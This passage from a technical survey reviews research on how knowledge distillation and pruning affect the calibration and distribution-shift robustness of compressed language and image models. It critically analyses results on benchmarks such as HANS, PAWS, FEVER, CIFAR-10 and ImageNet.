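CaOPD stops the student from copying the teacher's confidence. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces CaRE-KD, a two-part method intended to identify when the student shouldn't follow the teacher at all. In a preliminary experiment, the student's median improvement was 4% when the teacher was confident, but only 0.5% when the teacher was uncertain.

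One part works on each token. It compares how concentrated the two models' probabilities are, using

$$c(p)=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log|\mathcal V|}$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the teacher's distribution is at least as concentrated as the student's, the student trains with forward KL. Otherwise it trains with reverse KL, which lets it concentrate on a few of the teacher's options. Both losses are lowest when student and teacher match exactly, so this part changes how the student imitates an uncertain teacher but doesn't stop it from imitating.

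The other part, called Revival, does skip some training updates. It runs each model several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and computes the BALD score:

$$I=H\bigl(\text{average prediction}\bigr)-\text{average of }H\bigl(\text{each prediction}\bigr)$$

If every run gives two tokens 50% each, the score is zero because the runs agree. If half the runs give one token 99% and the other half give it 1%, the score is about 0.92 bits. Revival skips an update when the teacher's score is high for the teacher and the student's is low for the student. It doesn't directly compare the two models' certainty, so it may keep an update when the teacher is less certain than the student.

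Sengupta and colleagues tested CaRE-KD on general instructions, code and mathematics. It scored highest on three of the four code and mathematics tests and tied for highest on the fourth. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 73.9%, compared with 72.2% for the best other method. The gains on general instructions were smaller and less consistent. When a language model graded factual accuracy out of 100, CaRE-KD's GPT-2 student scored 21.0 and the best alternative 19.5, but with OpenLLaMA students the scores were 33.8 and 35.3.

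The researchers conclude that their students are better calibrated, but their main experiments don't report ECE. Factual accuracy is a different property from calibration, and the same distinction applies to the truthfulness tests in *UNICOMP*. The researchers' calibration theorem proves only that a student that converges to its teacher has the teacher's entropy, even if the teacher is overconfident. In the version of the token-level loss with a gradual switch, the gradient can push the student towards higher confidence when the teacher is uncertain.

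It is also unclear whether Revival finds the teacher's mistakes. The teacher's factual score was 25.2 where Revival skipped an update and 28.6 elsewhere, a difference that Sengupta and colleagues call suggestive but not statistically significant. The rule uses the student's consistency as a sign that it is right, but a student that is consistently wrong would also have a low score, and Revival would then leave its mistake uncorrected. The three runs per model also added about 42% to training time for general instructions and about 170% for code.

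### Confidence over many steps

An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, needs confidence that stays accurate over the whole series. Suppose that each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, so the agent completes all ten about 60% of the time. If it states 99% confidence at each step, multiplying those figures gives about a 90% chance of completing the task. A four-point error at each step becomes a 30-point error for the task. In practice, steps aren't independent, because a wrong action changes what the agent faces next.

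CaOPD produces one confidence estimate for each reply, and Zhang and colleagues leave confidence at each step of a longer task to future work. Their tool-use experiments measured whether the model chose the right action, which doesn't show how its confidence would change after a mistake.

They also suggest letting a small model answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger one, but they have not tested such a system. After CaOPD, their smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time but stated an average confidence of only about 30%. With a threshold of 50%, it could pass on many questions that it had answered correctly, leaving the larger model to do much of the work that the small one was meant to save.

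## Robustness of compressed BERT models to distribution shift

Overconfidence is only one way for a student to fail on unfamiliar data. It can also simply get more answers wrong. The statement that distillation harms robustness can mean any of three things:

1. The student is less accurate than its teacher on shifted data.
2. The student loses more accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data.
3. Distillation causes this extra loss, so a model of the same size trained without a teacher would avoid it.

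Suppose a teacher scores 90% on familiar data and 70% on shifted data, while its student scores 88% and 60%. The first two claims are true, because the student scores 2 points below the teacher on familiar data and 10 points below it on shifted data. But if an undistilled model of the student's size scores 85% and 60%, the third claim is false, because distillation improved accuracy on familiar data and made no difference on shifted data. The student's accuracy still drops more between familiar and shifted data than the undistilled model's (28 points compared with 25), so a measure based on that drop would make distillation look harmful.

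### BERT on tests that defeat shortcuts

Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and several compressed versions on three tasks. They tested each model on familiar data and on sets designed to defeat a shortcut:

- For MNLI, the language-inference benchmark, the shifted test is HANS, whose 30,000 pairs share most of their words.
- FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The claim's wording often gives the answer away, so two "symmetric" test sets of 712 examples each remove that clue.
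- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The PAWS test sets contain pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Can a dog catch a cold from a cat?" and "Can a cat catch a cold from a dog?" One set has 8,000 pairs from Wikipedia and the other has 677 from QQP.

All models trained for five passes over the data with the same learning rate. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The four six-layer models are the same size, and the pruning percentages refer to individual weights.

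| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia / QQP) | FEVER | Symmetric sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 90.9 | 48.9 / 34.7 | 86.2 | 58.9 / 64.5 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 89.9 | 48.1 / 34.6 | 84.5 | 51.9 / 60.4 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 / 31.0 | 84.2 | 53.4 / 60.7 |
| BERT's first six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 / 32.4 | 84.4 | 52.6 / 60.4 |
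| Six layers, pre-trained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 90.0 | 46.4 / 33.9 | 85.8 | 54.7 / 62.6 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 84.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 | 47.2 / 33.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 / 64.6 |
| 40% pruned | 84.0 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 46.6 / 32.4 | 86.4 | 57.2 / 64.0 |
| 60% pruned | 83.4 | 52.8 | 90.2 | 45.9 / 31.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 / 63.3 |
| 70% pruned | 81.8 | 52.2 | 89.5 | 45.4 / 30.7 | 85.9 | 56.6 / 63.3 |

DistilBERT lost more points on shifted data than on familiar data for MNLI and FEVER, but not for QQP. It lost 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.6 on HANS, the shifted test set for that task. On FEVER it lost 1.7 points, compared with 7.0 and 4.1 on the symmetric sets. On QQP it lost 1.0 point on familiar data and only 0.8 and 0.1 on the PAWS sets.

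The HANS scores need careful interpretation because they are so close to chance. HANS has two equally common answers, so a model that guesses will score about 50%. A model that always follows the shortcut of saying the second sentence follows whenever the words overlap will also score about 50%, because it will get nearly all of the "yes" pairs right and nearly all of the "no" pairs wrong. The overall score therefore doesn't distinguish between these two models. BERT itself was only 9.8 points above chance, and DistilBERT lost most of that margin, so any further damage to DistilBERT would hardly change its score.

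Even the uncompressed BERT scored below 50% on PAWS, a yes-or-no task. We would expect this from a model that treats shared words as evidence of shared meaning, because many PAWS pairs share words but differ in meaning. BERT therefore had little robustness on PAWS that distillation could reduce.

### Pruning with no loss on familiar data

Pruning gives clearer evidence for the second claim, because light pruning barely changed accuracy on familiar data. With 20% of its weights removed, BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI than before but 4.3 points lower on HANS, a drop that a developer testing only on MNLI would have missed.

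Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed whole attention heads. They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss was to switching it off, then removed the 28 least important of BERT's 144 heads. Three models pruned this way scored between 84.0% and 84.2% on MNLI, compared with 84.2% for the original, but their HANS scores fell from 59.8% to between 53.7% and 55.5%. Earlier research had found that light pruning can improve BERT's accuracy on familiar data, but these results suggest that the improvement doesn't carry over to shifted data.

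The effect was much smaller on the other tasks. With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy on the symmetric FEVER sets fell by 2.0 and 1.2 points. Each set has only 712 examples, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, though Du and colleagues call these drops substantial.

### The relative-bias ratio

To compare models whose familiar accuracy also differs, Du and colleagues first calculate the share of accuracy that a model $M$ loses between the familiar and shifted tests:

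$$\Delta_M=\frac{F_{\text{familiar}}-F_{\text{shifted}}}{F_{\text{familiar}}}$$

where $F$ is accuracy. They then divide the compressed model's share by BERT's:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT does. From MNLI to HANS, BERT loses a share of $(84.2-59.8)/84.2=0.290$. With 40% of its weights pruned, it loses $(84.0-54.7)/84.0=0.349$, so the ratio is 1.204.

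The same calculation gives about 1.304 for DistilBERT, but the paper reports 1.289. Rounding the accuracies is not enough to explain the difference. The researchers may have calculated a ratio for each run and then averaged them. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about whether DistilBERT is less robust than BERT, but it is larger than some of the differences Du and colleagues use to compare distilled and undistilled models.

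The ratio's definition also matters for that comparison because, when two models are equally accurate on shifted data, the one with higher accuracy on familiar data has the higher "bias". If BERT's first six layers had scored 82.3% on MNLI, like DistilBERT, instead of 80.8%, their ratio would have risen from 1.247 to 1.287 without any more mistakes on HANS.

### Whether distillation is the cause

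The two undistilled six-layer models are the controls for the third claim. The table shows the ratios that Du and colleagues published.

| Model | MNLI / HANS | FEVER | QQP / PAWS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
| BERT's first six layers | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pre-trained from scratch | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |

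The researchers conclude from the averages that compression plays a significant role in the students' poor robustness, beyond the effect of small size. The evidence for this is weak. DistilBERT's average ratio is only 0.004 higher than that of BERT's first six layers, and they don't report how much the ratios varied between runs. On QQP, both distilled models had lower ratios than both controls.

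The higher ratios on MNLI come largely from the distilled models' better scores on familiar data. On HANS, the distilled models scored 51.2% and 51.4%, and the controls 51.6% and 52.2%. These differences are at most one point, while the three head-pruned models differ from one another by up to 1.8 points despite having the same number of heads. All four six-layer models also score so close to chance that they can barely be distinguished on HANS.

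Du and colleagues also argue that capacity isn't the whole explanation, because head-pruned models of equal size had different HANS scores. This is reasonable evidence that parameter count isn't the only cause, as is the result for the model with 40% pruning, which has about as many parameters as DistilBERT but scored 3.5 points higher on HANS. However, the pruned model still has 12 layers, so depth may matter more than the number of weights. Neither comparison shows that imitating a teacher is harmful.

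DistilBERT and MiniLM had no teacher during fine-tuning, so the comparison with the controls tests only task-agnostic distillation. When the researchers fine-tuned MiniLM on the probabilities of a BERT model already trained on the task, its HANS score rose from 51.4% to 53.7% and its MNLI score stayed at 83.1%. Task-specific distillation seems to have made this student slightly more robust.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested this more directly in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* by training models of the same size with and without a teacher, at five sizes each of BERT, T5 and two families of image classifiers. They used MNLI with HANS and QQP with PAWS for the language tests, and ran each experiment three times. Besides ordinary training, they tried several "debiasing" methods, which discourage models from relying on shortcuts. A common one first trains a deliberately weak model,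 then trains the main model to focus on the examples the weak one gets wrong.

On average, students were 5.1 points less accurate than their larger teachers on familiar data and 7.3 points less accurate on shifted data, which again supports the first two claims. But when Cheng and colleagues compared distilled and undistilled language models of the same size, accuracy on shifted data differed by no more than about one point at every size. Distillation mainly improved accuracy on familiar data, which widened the gap between familiar and shifted accuracy, as in the invented example above.

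Cheng and colleagues describe the undistilled models as "less biased". That is true if bias means the gap, but the distilled and undistilled models have almost the same accuracy on shifted data. The averages also combine ordinary training with the debiasing methods, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation on an ordinary BERT student. The table gives a difference of 12.7 points between the teachers' and students' gaps, but the average differences in accuracy imply about 2.2, so one of the published averages must be wrong or calculated differently from the others.

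The image results are less reassuring. The shifted score was accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. With the second-largest teachers, distillation lowered this score by 2.3 to 7.5 points compared with training the same student alone, and the smallest students lost the most. With the largest teachers, the effect ranged from a 4.3-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. The third claim therefore has little support for language classifiers, but it may hold for some image classifiers trained on data with a strong shortcut.

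A larger teacher did not reliably help either. For the smallest students under ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a base-sized one widened the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that very small students lack the capacity to follow a much larger teacher. Students in the study also agreed with the largest teachers less often on shifted data than on familiar data, and the middle and later layers of student and teacher were less similar on shifted data. A student can apparently copy a teacher's behaviour on the training distribution without learning the features that let the teacher perform well on other data.

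### Easy and hard examples

Du and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to shortcuts. They propose that a compressed model keeps the simple rules that solve most training examples and loses the more complicated ones that solve the rest.

The test used an existing division of the MNLI development set, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. The division is based on a classifier that saw only the second sentence. The 5,488 pairs it classified correctly form the "easy" set, and the 4,302 it got wrong form the "hard" set. For each easy pair, either the second sentence alone contains a clue to the answer or the classifier guessed correctly by chance.

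With 40% of its weights pruned, BERT was 91.0% accurate on the easy pairs and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. With 85% pruned, the gap was 22.7 points. Heavier pruning therefore lowered accuracy more on the hard pairs, where that shortcut didn't help.

This fits the shortcut explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, and a weaker model usually makes its extra mistakes on difficult examples. The clue used to divide the pairs also differs from the word overlap that HANS tests. A stronger test would compare examples of equal difficulty that differ only in whether the shortcut gives the right answer.

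The researchers also say that compressed models tend to be overconfident on easy examples. If so, the students' confidence would be least trustworthy when a familiar clue appears in an unfamiliar context. However, the published results include only accuracy, not calibration.

### Softening the teacher on easy examples

The remedy that Du and colleagues propose, Robust Model Compression (RMC), makes the teacher less confident on examples that a shortcut probably solves. It has to find those examples without knowing what the shortcut is:

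1. Prune BERT to five levels, from 20% to 85% of its weights, and record each pruned model's loss on every training example.
2. Calculate the variance $v_i$ of the five losses for example $i$. A low variance means that the example is about as easy for a heavily pruned model as for a lightly pruned one.
3. Convert the variance into a difficulty score $d_i$ between $\alpha$ and 1:

$$d_i=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_i-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

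4. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power $d_i$ and rescale them so that they add up to one.
5. Train the student with a weight of 0.9 on these softened probabilities and 0.1 on the labels.

Raising probabilities to the power $d_i$ is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/d_i$, so RMC gives every example its own temperature. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for MNLI, which limits the temperature to 2. If the teacher gives the three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the student learns from those values unchanged when the example is the hardest, and from about 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08 when it is the easiest.

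The variance is a fairly good guide to difficulty. When the researchers used it to divide the development pairs into easy and hard, the result agreed with the existing division 82.8% of the time. However, RMC would treat as easy an example that every pruned model gets badly wrong, because five similarly high losses also have a low variance.

The table compares ways of fine-tuning MiniLM. Uniform softening is slight and the same for every example. Focal loss concentrates on difficult examples, and Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

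| Training of MiniLM | MNLI | HANS | FEVER symmetric sets | PAWS (Wikipedia / QQP) | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4 / 60.7 | 46.8 / 31.0 | 1.162 |
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1 | 53.7 | 56.5 / 61.0 | 46.7 / 31.8 | 1.103 |
| Uniform softening | 82.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 / 62.1 | 46.8 / 32.2 | 1.085 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 55.6 | 54.7 / 61.4 | 46.8 / 33.2 | 1.089 |
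| Just Train Twice | 82.8 | 55.7 | 53.8 / 61.7 | 47.0 / 32.9 | 1.083 |
| RMC | 83.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 / 63.3 | 47.0 / 33.4 | 1.041 |

RMC brought MiniLM within 2 points of BERT on HANS and slightly improved MiniLM's accuracy on in-distribution data. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 74.9% on the hard MNLI pairs and fell only from 90.9% to 90.6% on the easy ones. No method changed scores on the larger PAWS set much.

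RMC also worked for pruning. With 40% of the weights removed, it raised BERT's HANS score from 54.7% to 58.6%. The pruned model's scores on the symmetric FEVER sets, 61.9% and 66.4%, were higher than the uncompressed BERT's, and its average relative bias was 0.990. A compressed model can therefore depend less on some shortcuts than its teacher does. But Du and colleagues gave the uncompressed BERT only ordinary training. Retraining it on softened probabilities might have made it more robust too, so the results don't show that RMC removes the loss of robustness caused by compression itself.

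Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation lets the teacher stay confident on easy examples, whereas RMC does the opposite. Whether that confidence is justified depends on why an example is easy. If it is easy because of a clue that will be missing in deployment, the teacher's confidence will mislead the student, even if the teacher is perfectly calibrated on in-distribution data.

### The choice of distillation method

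Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *How to Select One Among All?*, asked how much robustness depends on the way a student learns. Their teacher was RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, and all their students started from DistilRoBERTa, a six-layer model with 82 million. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on labels with three distillation methods:

- Annealing-KD starts with a very soft version of the teacher's logits and gradually sharpens it. The student then trains on the labels.
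- MATE-KD hides 30% of the words in each training text, and a second network fills the gaps so as to make student and teacher disagree as much as possible. The student then learns to match the teacher on these texts as well as on the originals.
- ComKD, the researchers' own method, combines the two.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column applies Du and colleagues' ratio to the HANS results, with RoBERTa-large as the reference.

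| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (QQP) | Relative bias on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (teacher) | 90.2 | 78.2 | 91.5 | 43.3 | 1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, labels only | 83.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 34.8 | 2.26 |
| Annealing-KD | 84.5 | 61.2 | 91.6 | 35.8 | 2.07 |
| MATE-KD | 86.3 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 1.98 |
| ComKD | 87.2 | 68.6 | 91.6 | 35.2 | 1.60 |

These scores are better evidence about robustness than the six-layer BERT scores, because the teacher was well above chance on HANS and the students' scores had much more room to fall. The student trained only on labels lost 6.4 points on MNLI and 19.6 on HANS. With ComKD, the losses were 3.0 and 9.6. Even the best student therefore lost about three times as much on shifted data as on familiar data, though its loss on HANS was about half that of the student trained only on labels.

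On QQP, all the distilled students were at least as accurate as the teacher, but they were 5 to 8 points worse on PAWS, a drop that QQP accuracy alone would not have revealed. On PAWS, ComKD also lost the advantage it had on HANS and was barely better than fine-tuning.

Since every student had the same size and starting weights, the results suggest that task-specific distillation improves robustness to these shortcuts. Annealing-KD is the cleanest comparison because it adds no new text, and it gained 2.6 points on HANS. MATE-KD and ComKD also train on altered texts, so part of their advantage may come from more varied data. Training a model on those texts without a teacher would have separated the effect of the data from that of distillation. Li and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these tests, and some MNLI scores differ by up to about 2 points between two tables in their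 paper, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

The same study also tested adversarial robustness. Xu and colleagues had attacked each compressed BERT separately, which means that every model faced different altered texts. Li and colleagues instead pooled the altered texts:

1. The TextFooler program attacks every model by replacing up to 15% of the words in a text with synonyms.
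2. A filter discards altered texts whose internal representation is too close to the original's or too far from it.
3. The researchers take an equal number of the remaining texts from each model and test all the models on the whole collection.

Li and colleagues conclude that distilled students are more robust than fine-tuned ones but less robust than their teachers, and that training on altered texts helps most. The BERT-base teacher averaged 80.2 over seven tasks, compared with 75.9 for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, 78.4 for Annealing-KD, 79.2 for MATE-KD and 79.9 for ComKD. The order was the same with RoBERTa as the teacher.

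The pooled test was probably not very demanding, at least for BERT. On MNLI, the teacher scored 89.8% on the altered texts, compared with 84.6% on the ordinary development set. In the RoBERTa experiments, all five models scored about 37% on the altered MNLI texts, which is close to chance for three classes. Neither result separates robust models from fragile ones very well. The advantage of training on altered texts may also be partly specific to this attack, since both MATE-KD and TextFooler replace words.

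The choice of distillation method also matters for image models. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) trained students on only part of a teacher's task, using data containing an artificial shortcut. Students trained with simple distillation methods fell almost to chance on the test data, while those trained with a method that aligns the student's internal strategy with the teacher's remained accurate.

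### Rewritten examples and newer students

In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) tested newer models: a small student from the DeBERTa-v3 family, which descends from BERT, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative model fitted with a classification layer. Their method, Invariance-Weighted Distillation, is designed to find examples on which the teacher may be using a shortcut.

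Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, first rewrites each training example up to five times. The rewrites change features such as sentence structure, word overlap or negation while keeping the correct answer the same. If the teacher's predictions change between versions, it was probably relying on one of those features. The method measures the average disagreement $D_i$ between the teacher's predictions for all pairs of versions, and gives the example a weight in the distillation loss of

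$$w_i=e^{-D_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\tau=1$, a disagreement of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.90. When the weight is low, the student depends more on the label.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. SNLI is another language-inference dataset, based on image captions, so it tests robustness to a change of subject and style rather than reliance on a shortcut.

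| Student and training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, ordinary distillation | 82.0 | 52.3 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa, rewrites with equal weights | 85.3 | 61.0 | 80.2 |
| DeBERTa, rewrites with new weights | 84.7 | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen, ordinary distillation | 81.9 | 51.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen, rewrites with equal weights | 82.5 | 52.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen, rewrites with new weights | 83.2 | 55.0 | 80.6 |

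After ordinary distillation, both students scored near chance on HANS, as the six-layer BERT models did, but only about 4 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI. In the same experiments, a DeBERTa student trained to classify sentiment in film reviews fell only from 92.7% on those reviews to 91.4% on Yelp reviews. A model can therefore do well on new subjects and still fail badly when a shortcut it relies on stops working.

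For DeBERTa, nearly all the improvement on HANS came from the rewritten examples. The weights added 0.5 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. For Qwen, the weights added 2.2 points on HANS and 3.6 on SNLI. Small effects are not surprising, because the weights varied little. On MNLI, they averaged 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

More training data mattered at least as much. When Kannangara and Dutta increased the number of original MNLI examples from 5,000 to 50,000, the DeBERTa student's HANS score rose from 52.0% to 68.2%. So some of the apparent lack of robustness in a distilled model may be due to a small distillation set.

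In question answering, the rewrites lowered the DeBERTa student's F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 70.6 to 51.4 on the familiar test, SQuAD v2. They raised it from 39.5 to 55.1 on news articles and from 28.2 to 52.1 on questions typed into Google. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the rewrites moved the training data away from the familiar distribution. Alternatively, the student may have become less likely to leave a question unanswered. That would lower its score on SQuAD v2, which includes questions with no answer in the text, but could raise it on tests where most questions can be answered. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happened.

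Despite the paper's title, its main results don't show how much robustness the students inherited, because they omit the scores of the teachers and of undistilled students, which are needed to test the first and third claims. The results show that newer students can have the same weakness on HANS as DistilBERT, and that more varied training data can reduce it. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that better training data brought students closer to their teachers than the other remedies they tried. It reduced the average difference on shifted data from 7.3 to 5.4 points, compared with 5.9 for distilling through a series of progressively smaller models and 6.5 for starting the student from the teacher's weights.

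## Calibration of pruned image classifiers and language models

Pruning also makes a model smaller, but without a teacher. If pruned models become miscalibrated in the same way as distilled ones, lost capacity is a more likely cause than imitation. In experiments with attention heads, Du and colleagues showed that pruning can reduce BERT's accuracy on HANS without reducing it on familiar data. Studies of pruned models' confidence have reached opposite conclusions, mostly because researchers pruned, retrained and tested the models differently.

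### Pruned networks on CIFAR-10

*Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein, 2024) compares three pruning methods on ResNets and VGG networks, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. VGG networks are an older family of image classifiers without shortcut connections.

- Weight pruning is unstructured and starts with the smallest weights.
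- Filter pruning removes whole filters, the small grids of weights that scan an image for a pattern, starting with those whose weights are smallest in total.
- Channel pruning works on the filters' outputs, called channels. A penalty during training pushes each channel's scaling factor towards zero, and the method then removes the channels with the smallest factors.

They trained each network for 160 passes over the data, pruned it by 10% to 70%, and retrained it for 40 more passes. They ran every experiment three times and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Equal-width bins would put most predictions in the top bin, because networks are usually very confident on CIFAR-10.

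| Method | Networks | Pruning ratios with ECE similar to or below the unpruned network's |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | VGG-19, PreResNet-110 | Up to 70%, the highest tested (always below) |
| Filters | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | Up to 50% |
| Channels | VGG-19, ResNet-164 | Up to 40% and 50% respectively |

With heavier filter or channel pruning, ECE did not rise much above the unpruned network's.

The researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which corrupts images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion at five levels of severity. Pruned networks were about as accurate as unpruned ones, except that the channel-pruned ResNet-164 became less accurate at pruning ratios of about 60% and above. The pruned networks' ECE was also similar or lower. But the unpruned networks also performed poorly at the highest severity, where their accuracy fell from over 90% to below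 55% and their ECE rose by more than 400%.

The pruning ratios overstate how much Mitra and colleagues removed from some networks. In ResNet-110, they pruned filters only in the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, about a sixth of the layers. The retraining is a bigger problem, because they describe 40 extra passes for the pruned networks only, and part of the improvement in ECE may come from those passes. Giving an unpruned network the same extra training would separate the effect of pruning from that of retraining.

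### Why removing capacity might reduce overconfidence

A network with enough capacity can fit every training label, and training then keeps rewarding it for higher confidence. Suppose that a network classifies a share $a$ of its training examples correctly in a two-class task, and gives every answer the same confidence $p$. Its average cross-entropy is

$$-a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=a$. With $a=0.95$, the best confidence is 0.95. With $a=1$, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. The same network may get only 93% of new images right, so it is overconfident on them. A pruned network that can no longer fit every training label would make some confident mistakes during retraining, and the loss would push its confidence down.

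Mitra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a network with half its weights may still be able to fit nearly all of CIFAR-10's training labels. Lower confidence also doesn't guarantee a lower ECE. Suppose a network is 90% accurate with an average confidence of 96%, a gap of 6 points. If pruning lowers confidence to 91%, the gap shrinks to 3 points if accuracy falls to 88%, but grows to 11 points if accuracy falls to 80%.

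### Sparse ImageNet networks on new tasks

Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*, found that pruning made calibration worse. They took ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet and pruned in three ways, then adapted them to eight other image datasets by visual prompting. This method leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to add to every image, along with a table that maps ImageNet classes to the new ones. A breed of cat, for example, might stand for an unrelated category.

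The unpruned network had the lowest ECE on all eight datasets, regardless of the pruning method, and ECE generally rose with sparsity. For one group of pruned networks, ECE stayed around 10% on most datasets but exceeded 20% on photographs of pet breeds, even with the lightest pruning. Many of these networks had matched or beaten the unpruned one on ImageNet itself, so their ImageNet scores did not indicate that their ECE would be higher.

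| | Mitra and colleagues | Misra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Sparsity | Up to 70% | 80% to 98% for two of the three methods |
| Training after pruning | All remaining weights | Pixel border and class table only |
| Test data | CIFAR-10, clean and corrupted | Eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 |
| Effect on ECE | Similar or lower at moderate ratios | Higher |

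The training regime is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the choice of test dataset, which can't fully explain it because both studies include CIFAR-10. Mitra and colleagues let the remaining weights adjust to the task on which they measured confidence, while Misra and colleagues kept weights that pruning had fitted to ImageNet. Misra and colleagues' networks were also much sparser. Fine-tuning all the weights of those networks on the new datasets, at several levels of sparsity, would show how much each difference matters.

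Misra and colleagues also measured confidence on wrong answers by how far the probabilities were from uniform. In the pruned networks, this confidence rose or fluctuated as sparsity increased, even though accuracy fell. In quantized networks, confidence fell along with accuracy, and ECE stayed the same or improved as precision dropped from 32 bits to 2.

This fits the *UNICOMP* finding that quantization preserves reliability better than some other methods, but the comparison with pruning is confounded. The quantized networks were Transformers, not ResNets, and the quantization method used distillation during training, so a teacher may have helped prevent overconfidence.

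### Compression-identified exemplars

Earlier work helps explain why CIFAR-10 might be an easy test. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. They then looked for test images on which the most common prediction at a given pruning level differed from that of the unpruned networks. They called these images "pruning identified exemplars", and a follow-up paper renamed them "compression-identified exemplars". Finding them does not require correct labels.

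| Weights removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Exemplars among 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68 | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 5,136 |

Removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by the equivalent of only 110 images but changed the most common answer for 1,819. As with DistilBERT and its teacher, average accuracy does not show most of these changes because corrections offset new mistakes. It also combines the exemplars with many more easy images. The unpruned networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the exemplars identified at 90% pruning, compared with 81.2% of the other images.

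On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points and made exemplars of 2.2% of the images, compared with 10.3% for ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues suggest that even a heavily pruned network has enough capacity for ten classes of small images. Pruning lowered accuracy much more on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 37.9% with 70% of the weights removed, and to 25.3% with 90% removed. Mitra and colleagues' finding that pruning does little harm to robustness may therefore not hold on harder tasks.

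Not all the exemplars are evidence of damage from pruning. Rounding the weights from 32 to 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 2,019 exemplars, more than light pruning did. Separately trained groups of networks may disagree on about that many ambiguous images. Comparing two groups of unpruned networks would measure this background level. The 5,136 exemplars at 90% pruning are well above it.

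Many exemplars are also poor test images. In a sample examined by 85 people, the label was judged wrong or inadequate for 20% of exemplars and 9% of other images. They found several objects in 59% of exemplars and 40% of the others. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) adds that not every exemplar represents a problem and that finding exemplars requires training many models.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) also looked for damage that overall accuracy hides, this time among groups of people. Their networks classified photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks mistook non-blond men for blond rose by half, from 0.9% to about 1.4%. The relative increase for women was only 6%. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs,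 and the researchers conclude that pruning preserves average accuracy by losing accuracy on rare cases.

Pruning did affect men and women differently, but which group it harmed more depends on the type of error. The share of blond people whom the networks failed to identify as blond rose by 40% for women and only 8% for men, although it was already 63% for men. Total error rose by about a quarter for both.

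### Removing attention layers from language models

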